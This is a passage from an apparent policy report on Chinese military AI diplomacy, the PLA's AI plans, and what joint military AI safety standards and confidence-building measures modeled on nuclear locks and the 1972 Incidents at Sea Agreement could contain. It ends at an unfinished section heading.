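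Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation to the REAIM summit at A Coruña in February 2026. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes a translation of the ministry's summary of Li's remarks. The principles Li presented were almost the same as those of April 2025, but he added a promise of "policy transparency" and pointed to China's use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian aid. Neither China nor the United States signed the summit's declaration.

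Ambassador Shen Jian spoke in Geneva on June 15, 2026, at the start of a gathering that *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first on military AI under UN auspices. Shen called military AI an irreversible trend and linked the Chinese position to President Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, according to Fudan University's short summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The summary mentions no new mechanism.

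On September 23, China's permanent representative to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always hold final decision-making power over military AI. He also opposed the use of AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, both of which international humanitarian law already prohibits. Much of the speech, as 中国军网 summarizes it, was about trade and technology, including the right of countries to choose their own AI suppliers. Fu returned to that theme on November 24, urging the Council to protect peaceful uses of technology and not to overstretch the concept of national security (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

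### What the recurring demands would require

To refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, a state would have to stop short of some level of superiority even if it could go further. China has not said how to measure that level, or whether it depends on the number of weapons, the speed of targeting or something else. The principle would mostly constrain whichever country is ahead, since a country that is still catching up could accept it while changing little. China's State Council Information Office almost certainly has the United States in mind, since it accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority and compares Chinese defense spending with that of the United States.

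A requirement for human control would be more demanding if states took the wording literally. A person can suspend a drone in flight only through a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Chinese specialists doubted whether the PLA could maintain communications in a high-intensity war. A strict rule would therefore require a weapon to break off its attack when it loses contact, and an enemy that knew this could defeat the weapon by jamming the link.

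The Chinese texts do not specify what the person in control must do. Fu's "final power of decision" might mean that an officer must approve every target, or only that a commander must order the mission. The rule applies to "relevant weapon systems," which seems to leave out decision-support systems and tools like the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

"Tiered and categorized" management means sorting systems by risk and type and applying stricter controls to more dangerous ones. An armed force might require only a basic test for a program that orders spare parts, but long trials and a senior officer's approval for a drone that attacks people. In 2022 China suggested distinctions that could help with the sorting, such as between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and those aimed at people.

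China has not published a list of tiers, the criteria for assigning a system to one, or the tests each would involve. It wants countries to decide on their own measures according to their "national situation." Two armies could then put the same drone in different tiers without breaking a rule. China proposed no joint work beyond exchanging experience through case studies, scenario workshops and similar activities. These could still be useful, because officers who work through the same scenario would learn how the other side classifies its systems.

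China's demand for UN-led frameworks and standards based on broad consensus is partly about who writes the rules. It would move rule-making from groups of like-minded states to bodies where China has a seat and, under the consensus rule, can block a text. China has not consistently named one body for this. It has supported the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a new AI institution discussed within the UN framework, and a "universal international regime" for military AI. Fu described the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, while Shen, in the Fudan summary, wanted it to play "an appropriate role." China has also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu presented as the first intergovernmental organization for AI. The available summary of his speech includes no specific military AI task for it.

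It is also unclear what "standards" means here. In July 2026 Xi called for countries to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026)), but he was speaking at a conference on AI in general. Technical standards for civilian products often aim to make them compatible. A military safety standard would have to specify something different, such as how often a targeting system may err before an army withdraws it.

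To widen developing countries' access to AI, China proposes that richer states help poorer ones build the capacity to govern it, for example by training officials and test engineers, and that all states remove barriers to technology. In practice, removing barriers would require the United States to relax its export controls on advanced chips, which would help China at least as much as the poorer countries on whose behalf it makes the demand. China asks for access only for peaceful uses, but it acknowledges that the same technology has military uses. It has not explained how a seller could tell that a data center will train only civilian models, or how free access fits with its own call to limit the proliferation of military AI.

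None of these papers proposes a way to verify compliance. China does accept intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by its own count had received 701 by the end of 2024. On nuclear weapons, though, it argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most, and Li's promise at A Coruña followed the same approach. Rivals can learn China's stated plans from such statements, but not what its systems can do or how well they work.

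### The autonomous weapons China would ban

China listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes in it or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

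China proposed a legal instrument against weapons that have all five characteristics. It was modeled on the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had fielded it widely. China wrote that the characteristics should include these five but not be limited to them. If a weapon must still have every listed characteristic to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban.

In a hypothetical case, an operator launches an attack drone toward an area behind enemy lines, where it spends two hours searching for armored vehicles. Its image-recognition software, which engineers froze before deployment, selects a vehicle, and the drone dives at it without human approval. This drone is an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense. The operator can recall it by radio unless the enemy jams the signal.

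| Characteristic | Drone with a working radio link | Same drone after jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | No; the operator can intervene | Arguably |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No; it looks for armored vehicles | No |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No; the software is frozen | No |

The drone falls outside the ban in both cases, even if its software often mistakes buses for armored vehicles, because a weapon built to distinguish targets, however badly it does so, is not one that kills regardless of target. Other law could still forbid its use. After jamming, however, the drone also fails to meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, which require that people be able to suspend it at any time. Many of the weapons that worry other governments could likewise fall into neither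 of China's two categories.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could attack its own troops and nobody could stop it. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls China's position comfortable, "with little risk." It argues that the Chinese approach leaves considerable room for systems that a human only supervises, and notes that China kept the threshold unchanged through the 2025 Geneva sessions.

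China defended the definition by arguing that autonomy at one stage of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could take away legitimate means of defense. For example, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself does not kill anyone. China also argued that widening the discussion makes it harder to reach any result. This is a reasonable point about negotiations, but a definition can be narrow without requiring all five characteristics at once. States could, for instance, ban any lethal weapon that nobody can stop. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments at the CCW review conference of November 2026 agreed to more talks and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. It attributes the weak outcome to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

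### The PLA's own plans

While Chinese diplomats call for restraint, the PLA is trying to adopt AI quickly. It calls this "intelligentization," the last of three stages of modernization. The PLA first acquires modern weapons, then connects them through information technology, and finally uses AI to manage the resulting data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. It wants to match or surpass the US military by the middle of the century. According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027 include developing its information networks and AI in parallel, and it has made 2035 a milestone for modernizing its forces.

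*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Their main subject was the "kill chain," the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA authors want AI to combine data from different branches of the armed forces, coordinate groups of machines and shorten the time before a strike. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent combat systems could enable "instant kills." The articles also often discussed logistics, including warehousing and the delivery of supplies to the front.

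Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journal articles may describe more than units actually do, but there is other evidence that the PLA is acting on the plans. Bresnick cites research showing that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, target recognition and predictive maintenance, and Yuan mentions robot dogs that run on software from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

China can adopt military AI without contradicting the diplomatic texts, because it has never offered to give it up. Li said at A Coruña that China would continue intelligentization. The tension is greatest over military advantage. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the strategy aims to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries." Such a gap is hard to distinguish from the kind of advantage China asks others not to seek.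 Zeng's "instant kills" also fit poorly with human control, because having a person judge a target slows the process.

### Reasons for skepticism and for taking the proposals seriously

Skeptics regard the proposals as a way for China to constrain its rivals while giving up little itself. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the first position paper as "gibberish" within weeks of its publication. That is too harsh, since the position paper contains identifiable demands, but it does not prevent China from building autonomous weapons.

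China also uses its principles to criticize the United States. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's defense ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Spokesperson Jiang Bin replied that human primacy must prevail and that all relevant weapons must be under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Jiang may have been right about the principle, but China risks little by raising it because it publishes no details of its own controls.

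Some of the most useful evidence for the skeptics comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at the state-run Beijing Daily, who gave several reasons for China's refusal to sign at A Coruña. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Jin objected to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and to the lack of any mechanism to offset the lead of the countries that moved first. But he also wrote that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy military AI without unreasonable constraints. This is one reporter's analysis, not an official explanation. The complaint about vagueness is awkward for Beijing because its own texts rely on words such as "prudent" and "responsible."

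Articles that Chinese specialists write for one another give some reason to take the proposals more seriously. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote another 16. Many authors were wary of using AI systems that were not trustworthy enough. They worried that such systems could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on their own side, and they considered the PLA's testing and standards inadequate. The articles were for a domestic audience, so their authors had less reason to try to impress foreigners. However, Bresnick does not claim that the articles influence policy, and censorship may have removed stronger criticism.

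Officials have expressed similar fears in public. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must make sure "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and other statements as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate. MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, and it selected the quotations to make that case. Most of them are about losing control of AI in general, not weapons.

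The more recent military literature is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors discussed scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI, but paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Opinion may have shifted between the two studies as the PLA moved from debating AI to fielding it. The samples also differ, because Bresnick included civilian academics and industry engineers and looked specifically for articles about obstacles.

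Even sincere worry about unreliable systems does not necessarily lead to support for common rules. An officer who distrusts a targeting program can ask for better data and longer trials, and China can provide both without an international agreement. The incentive to negotiate is stronger for nuclear weapons, because better testing at home would not protect China from an error in an American warning system. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that AI could shorten decision times and produce false assessments in a crisis, and that neither side could predict how the other's system would behave. But these analysts also fear that American AI will work well enough to find China's missile launchers and submarines, a problem that no safety standard would solve.

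## What joint safety standards for military AI would contain

Under a joint safety standard for military AI, several armed forces would apply the same requirements to their own systems. The United States, China and Russia have never agreed on one, and neither China's papers nor the Xiangshan Forum has produced a public draft. But negotiators could build on rules that governments and engineering bodies have already written for many of the same problems. A full standard would probably need seven parts: a shared vocabulary, testing and evaluation methods, limits on where and how long a system may act, rules for shutting it down, resistance to manipulation, records for investigating accidents, and operator training.

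### Texts that negotiators could build on

The most detailed public text is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order on weapons with autonomous functions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before units receive them. Their review covers the test plans or results, protection against tampering and the legal review, among other things. Some weapons are exempt from this senior-level approval, including defenses that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the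 directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Two companion texts from the Department of Defense cover testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage, when engineers are still looking for faults.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that haste would weaken it and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). But Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change." A joint standard would have to copy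 or cite a fixed edition of the directive, because other countries could hardly commit to a text that Washington might revise every year.

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defense: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to military systems but contain no tests. In February 2023 a NATO review board started work on a certification standard meant to turn the principles into checks that developers and armed forces could carry out, but China and Russia have no part in that work.

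American and Chinese experts both sit on the civil AI standards committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee has published ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary, and ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most image recognition. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States, has standards for fail-safe design (IEEE 7009) and for the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE 7001). An arms maker may follow any of these standards voluntarily, but none of them deals with the decision to use force.

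China also has a large civil program for AI standards. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies, called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. The guidelines have no heading for defense, but several of their headings are relevant to drone swarms, including terminology, testing, computer vision, robots and "group intelligence."

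| Part of a joint standard | Closest existing text | Military use today |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989; terminology standards under the MIIT plan | No military terms or defense heading |
| Test and evaluation | Department of Defense manual and Department of Defense guidebook; NATO certification work | Yes, for US forces and NATO respectively |
| Limits on time and area | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for US weapons only |
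| Shutdown and fail-safe behavior | IEEE 7009; Directive 3000.09 | The IEEE text is general; the directive covers US weapons |
| Resistance to manipulation | Directive 3000.09; ISO/IEC 24029 | The directive covers US weapons; the ISO series is general |
| Accident records | IEEE 7001 | General; no rules for combat |
| Operator training | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for US weapons only |

The right-hand column has a large gap because the directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, which leaves out most decision-support software.

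### A shared vocabulary

Two armies cannot run the same test on "autonomous weapons" if they disagree about which weapons those are. Even within the United States the term has no agreed meaning, which *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) presents as a critical gap in the country's effort to put AI into weapons.

American, ISO and Chinese definitions each classify the drone described earlier, which searches for armored vehicles and attacks one without human approval, differently. Under the American directive it is autonomous. ISO/IEC 22989 reserves that word for a system that can change its own goals or its intended area of use without outside control. The drone can only hunt armored vehicles, so in ISO's terms it is highly automated but not autonomous. It also falls outside China's 2022 definition of an unacceptable weapon.

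The American categories also depend on how people use a weapon. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the targets they chose will be in view when its seeker switches on. If the crew fired the same missile into an area where it might find any vehicle of a certain type, the missile would be selecting the target itself. A standard would have to certify a weapon together with its procedures, because one that applied only to hardware would not capture this difference.

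*Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a wider definition. It argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, while the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once. CSIS would also treat that software as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This would close an important loophole, but if states read the definition strictly, it would still exclude programs that recommend targets and wait for approval. A joint vocabulary would therefore need a separate entry, and separate tests, for decision-support systems.

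The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), according to a translator's note to the MIIT guidelines. Negotiators who agree in English on a "safety" standard might therefore find that the Chinese text also covers cyberattacks. The reports on terminology from the Tsinghua–Brookings talks are a possible starting point for defining such terms.

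### Testing methods and the number of trials

Militaries use test and evaluation, a set of trials and analyses, to decide whether a system works well enough to field. The Department of Defense guidebook lists several methods that suit AI. In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail, for example with decoys. Cognitive instrumentation gives testers access to the software's intermediate steps, so they can see whether it recognized a tank by its shape or by the mud around it. Under task-based certification, as with a pilot's license, a system earns approval for one task at a time and may perform only the tasks approved so far.

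A joint standard could prescribe such methods without setting a single pass mark. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the 2012 version had said "ensure," which is stronger. "Sufficient confidence" more accurately describes what tests can provide, and statistics can quantify that confidence.

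Suppose two countries agree that a targeting system must fail less than once in 10,000 uses, and that a developer must show this with 95% confidence. Let *p* be the highest acceptable failure rate, here 0.0001. If a system fails at exactly that rate, the chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without any failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The developer wants enough trials that a system this bad would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

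(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.0001, the answer is 29,956 trials without a failure. Engineers use the shortcut 3/*p*, which gives 30,000, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The shortcut gives 300 trials for a limit of one failure in 100, and 3 million for one in a million.

If the system fails once during testing, the developer needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a system that fails only once in 20,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

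At 100 trials a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days. If each trial destroyed a $50,000 drone, the drones would cost $1.5 billion. Developers would therefore fly reusable drones without warheads, or simulate most of the trials. Simulation is cheap, but runs that differ only in trivial details mostly repeat the same trial, so 30,000 of them do not amount to 30,000 independent trials.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation applies only to the conditions of the trials. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which it defines as performing without failure "under given conditions," from robustness, which is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Thirty thousand successes in a desert are evidence of reliability in deserts. Suppose that one wartime use in 100 takes place in snow, where the software fails one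 time in 10. Even if it never fails anywhere else, its overall failure rate is one in 1,000, ten times the limit. The developer would not have discovered this from trials without snow, because the software would have passed all of them.

If the trials had included snow in the right proportion, about 300 would have been in snow, and about 30 of those would have failed. So the choice of conditions matters more than the total number of trials. A joint standard could require developers to list the conditions they tested, report the number of trials in each, and treat any other condition as untested. The directive similarly requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

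Enemies make reliability even harder to establish through testing. A failure that would occur once in 10,000 ordinary uses can occur in nearly every use once an opponent finds its cause. No number of routine trials can rule that out. Adversarial tests help, but they can only show that a system resists the tricks the test team thought of.

Combat provides far more trials than any test range. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, though people still steer most of them. At that scale, even a strict safety limit would allow regular accidents, since a failure rate of one in 10,000 would average ten failures per 100,000 flights. Combat data could reveal rare faults, but only if investigators recovered the records and could distinguish software errors from jamming or enemy fire.

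A standard also has to define what counts as a failure. The directive focuses on "unintended engagements," the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. It also counts a system's inability to perform as intended as a failure, explicitly rejecting the idea that a weapon is safe if it never fires. Two countries could run identical trials and report very different failure rates if one counted missed tanks and the other counted only civilian vehicles hit.

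### Limits on time and place, and how a system stops

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area limits that the commander chooses. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator.

Time limits are valuable because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of vehicles the drone examines. Suppose it examines 50 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes one in 1,000 for an armored vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 2.5% in half an hour and 9.5% in two hours. The commander can therefore reduce the danger to civilians by shortening the flight, without any change to the software.

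A joint standard could require every such weapon to have a time limit, a boundary and a list of permitted target types. The crew would set these before launch, and the targeting software could not change them. Testers could check these limits fairly cheaply. For example, they could send a drone toward its boundary 300 times. If it turned back every time, that would support a claim that it fails less than once in 100 attempts under those conditions. The time limit would be more reliable than the boundary. A drone needs accurate position data to stay within a boundary, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals, but a clock inside the drone needs no signal.

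Shutdown is harder to standardize because the safest action depends on the machine. A ground robot can stop where it is. A drone has to land, fly home or crash somewhere harmless, and a missile seconds from impact may have no safe option. If a ship's missile defense switches itself off at the first sign of a fault, the crew may die. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design in general, but a military version would need a separate safe state for each class of weapon, and probably for each phase of its mission.

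Runtime assurance, another method in the guidebook, could help. Engineers pair the complex AI with a much simpler program that monitors it and takes over if it crosses a fixed limit, such as a boundary or a minimum distance from friendly troops. Nobody can test a neural network on every input, but engineers can sometimes prove that a few hundred lines of ordinary code will always work correctly. But the monitor cannot detect whether the vehicle ahead is a bus, so it is much better at enforcing limits on movement and time than at preventing mistaken identity.

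A draft U.S. law would go further than the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June 2026, and it would require ways to intervene in or terminate an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But once jamming cuts the operator's link, a standard would have to rely on limits already built into the weapon.

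No government would give another party access to the off switch for its military AI. The White House memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable the AI systems American forces depend on. A joint standard could therefore require a shutdown function, but each country would build its own and keep sole access to it.

### Protection from tampering, accident records and training

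The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and trials against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI with new data. This is sensible, since an army that discovers in wartime that painted plywood fools its drones will want to fix the fault within days. But an enemy could try to insert false data through the update channel, and an update may change the behavior that earlier trials measured.

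The Department of Defense deals with the second problem by requiring tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it does not require the whole series to be repeated. A joint standard might do the same and classify updates by how much retesting they need. A new map might need only a short set of checks. A retrained recognition model would need most of its trials again, because retraining can alter its response to images unrelated to the fault being fixed.

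Records would help investigators find out why a system failed. After the Minab school strike, it would have been useful to know how old the targeting information was, what the software recommended and how long anyone spent checking it. A standard log could contain the software version, the source and date of each piece of data, the confidence score, the person who approved the strike and the time between recommendation and approval. The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Liang reports that it would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they are more common than disasters and the people involved survive to describe what happened.

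The same draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. A written requirement for trials achieves little without enough people to run or supervise them.

IEEE 7001 sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, and is a good model for the format of a log. But a one-way attack drone destroys its own memory when it succeeds. Either the drone would have to transmit its log before impact, which an enemy might detect or jam, or the control station would have to keep whatever it received before the link broke.

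The directive requires the armed services to certify that training has taught operators a system's abilities and limits, including how it behaves when an enemy interferes. Similarly, *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by experts in the Chinese-hosted Defense AI and Arms Control Network, calls for users to understand the consequences of using a system and for designers to avoid "cognitive overload." The draft would also forbid lethal autonomous weapons. Neither the directive nor the draft includes a pass-or-fail test for operators.

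Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a fake weapon into the picture of a real bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices it. An army could measure automation bias in the same way, by putting false recommendations into exercises run at wartime speed and counting how many its operators reject. If operators caught nine errors in ten with a minute to decide but only three in ten with five seconds, commanders would know that human approval was a much weaker safeguard when decisions had to be made in seconds.

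### What rivals could share

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to share, since an enemy gains almost nothing from knowing how Americans define "failure." Test methods are the next easiest. The United States has already cleared the directive and the 2024 testing manual for public release, so Chinese engineers can download them. The 2026 memorandum also ordered American agencies to standardize their test methods for AI in national security and publish them where appropriate. The two governments could compare such methods in their talks on AI without letting each other inspect any weapons.

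Militaries have reason to keep test results secret. If an army reported that its drone recognizes tanks 99% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog, its opponent would move tanks in fog. A specific weakness, such as a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a truck, would be even more valuable, because the opponent could use it until the drone's owner retrained the software. The Pentagon does not tell even the American public which weapons go through review under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific systems.

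Test methods, like results, can reveal sensitive information. A complete test plan lists the climates, targets and enemy tricks that an army expects to face, and a rival could infer war plans from it. States could share the structure of a test and keep their own scenarios secret. They could also write a few neutral scenarios together, such as a crowded shipping lane with fishing boats and no warships.

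Unofficial talks have already tried something like this. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's CISS, summarizes four meetings held in 2024 and 2025. It describes a scenario in which a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. The participants noted that agencies and countries lacked standard procedures for communicating after such an incident. They also recommended exchanging information on technical vulnerabilities. Such exchanges are unrealistic for weapons, for the reasons above. They make more sense for faults in commercial chips or open-source software that both sides use, because each side has the fault and either might find it first.

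The exchange goes further in civil AI. In July 2026, Chinese, European, Russian and American delegates attended a standards forum in Shanghai where Chinese organizations released a set of AI benchmarks, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026). One aim was mutual recognition, under which one country accepts the results of tests done in another. Manufacturers want this because it saves them a second test before they sell abroad. The Pentagon does not buy Chinese targeting software, so rival armed forces lack the commercial motive that makes civil standards spread and would need a different reason to adopt common ones.

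### The precedent of the nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, later known as permissive action links. The lock interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon, so that a thief, an allied officer or a disobedient American crew cannot set off a nuclear explosion without the code. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans as surely as an authorized one.

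McNaughton explained the purpose of the locks but kept their design secret. This posed very little risk to the United States, since knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone open it. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Moscow had strong reasons of its own to keep control of its weapons.

Washington was much more cautious about the hardware. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s, and that the Bush administration later made the same choice about Pakistan. In both cases officials feared that doing so would reveal too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis feared that American parts might contain a hidden switch to disable their warheads. Distrust on the receiving side was therefore part of the reason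 that devices were harder to share than ideas.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a simple design rule, such as requiring a timer that targeting software cannot override. The United States could recommend the rule to China in one sentence, Chinese engineers could build the timer without American parts, and neither country would learn how to defeat the other's drones. A rule that drones must turn back when they lose contact is less suitable, because an enemy could exploit it by jamming the link. States could agree that a weapon must respond safely to a lost link, while each keeps its weapons' specific response secret.

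### Would safer weapons be better weapons?

The strength of the nuclear precedent depends on the fact that the locks did not make a warhead more powerful or more accurate. In AI, safety and performance often improve together. If engineers use a test method to learn why their software confuses buses with armored vehicles, they can correct the error, and the weapon will then hit fewer buses and destroy more armored vehicles. Critics can therefore object that teaching a rival to test AI properly helps it prepare for war.

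Chinese sources give this objection some support. Some of the defense specialists Bresnick studied warned that untrustworthy AI would also be less effective in war. If distrust is slowing the PLA down, better methods might let it field new weapons sooner. More reliable weapons might also make commanders more willing to use them.

Accidents with one country's military AI can harm the other country too. If a Chinese drone mistook an American patrol aircraft for a target in peacetime and shot it down, the crew would die and Washington would have to decide quickly whether Beijing had meant to attack. Better procedures at US Special Operations Command would have protected China as well, by preventing the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

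This reply is convincing for peacetime encounters and for anything near nuclear weapons, where neither government wants to start a fight by mistake. It is weaker once a war has begun. An army usually wants enemy missiles to miss, so it has little reason to help make them more accurate unless they are hitting civilians or threaten to widen the war.

The objection also assumes that a shared manual would transfer much skill, which is doubtful. Good testing depends heavily on experienced engineers, instrumented ranges and large collections of labeled images, and nobody proposes to share those. A manual alone would therefore also do less to make a rival's weapons safe than its supporters might hope.

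The two arguments apply more strongly to some of the seven parts of a standard than to others. Timers, boundaries, accident logs and operator examinations mostly restrain a weapon or the people using it, and do little to help it find a target. Methods for making image recognition robust against camouflage and decoys greatly improve a weapon's ability to find targets. Rival countries could start with the restraints and leave the recognition methods to their own laboratories, but the joint standard would then largely omit mistaken identity, the error most likely to kill civilians.

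## Confidence-building measures and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Confidence-building measures cover encounters between rival armed forces. They can make these encounters safer without the two sides agreeing on how either builds or tests its machines. Many proposals for military AI use the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, as a model.

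### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft flew low over the other side's warships. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea during a close pass by the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Washington had already proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each, and the two sides signed the agreement on May 25, 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

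*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) goes through the rules of the 1972 agreement article by article. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and could not hinder the maneuvers of a formation. A ship watching another had to keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Pilots had to approach ships with caution, especially those launching or recovering aircraft, and could not perform aerobatics over them. Both sides also had to give advance notice of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement did not limit how many warships either side could build or where on the high seas they could sail.

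Other rules banned acts that a nervous crew might mistake for the start of an attack. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, lists them. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, fire flares toward them, or shine searchlights into a ship's bridge or a cockpit. Ships explain their movements using international signals and a special code that the two navies adopted in 1974. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and to submarines only when surfaced. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protection to civilian ships.

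The agreement requires ships to stay "well clear" of each other but sets no minimum distance, so two captains can honestly disagree about whether a pass was too close.

### The annual reviews and their results

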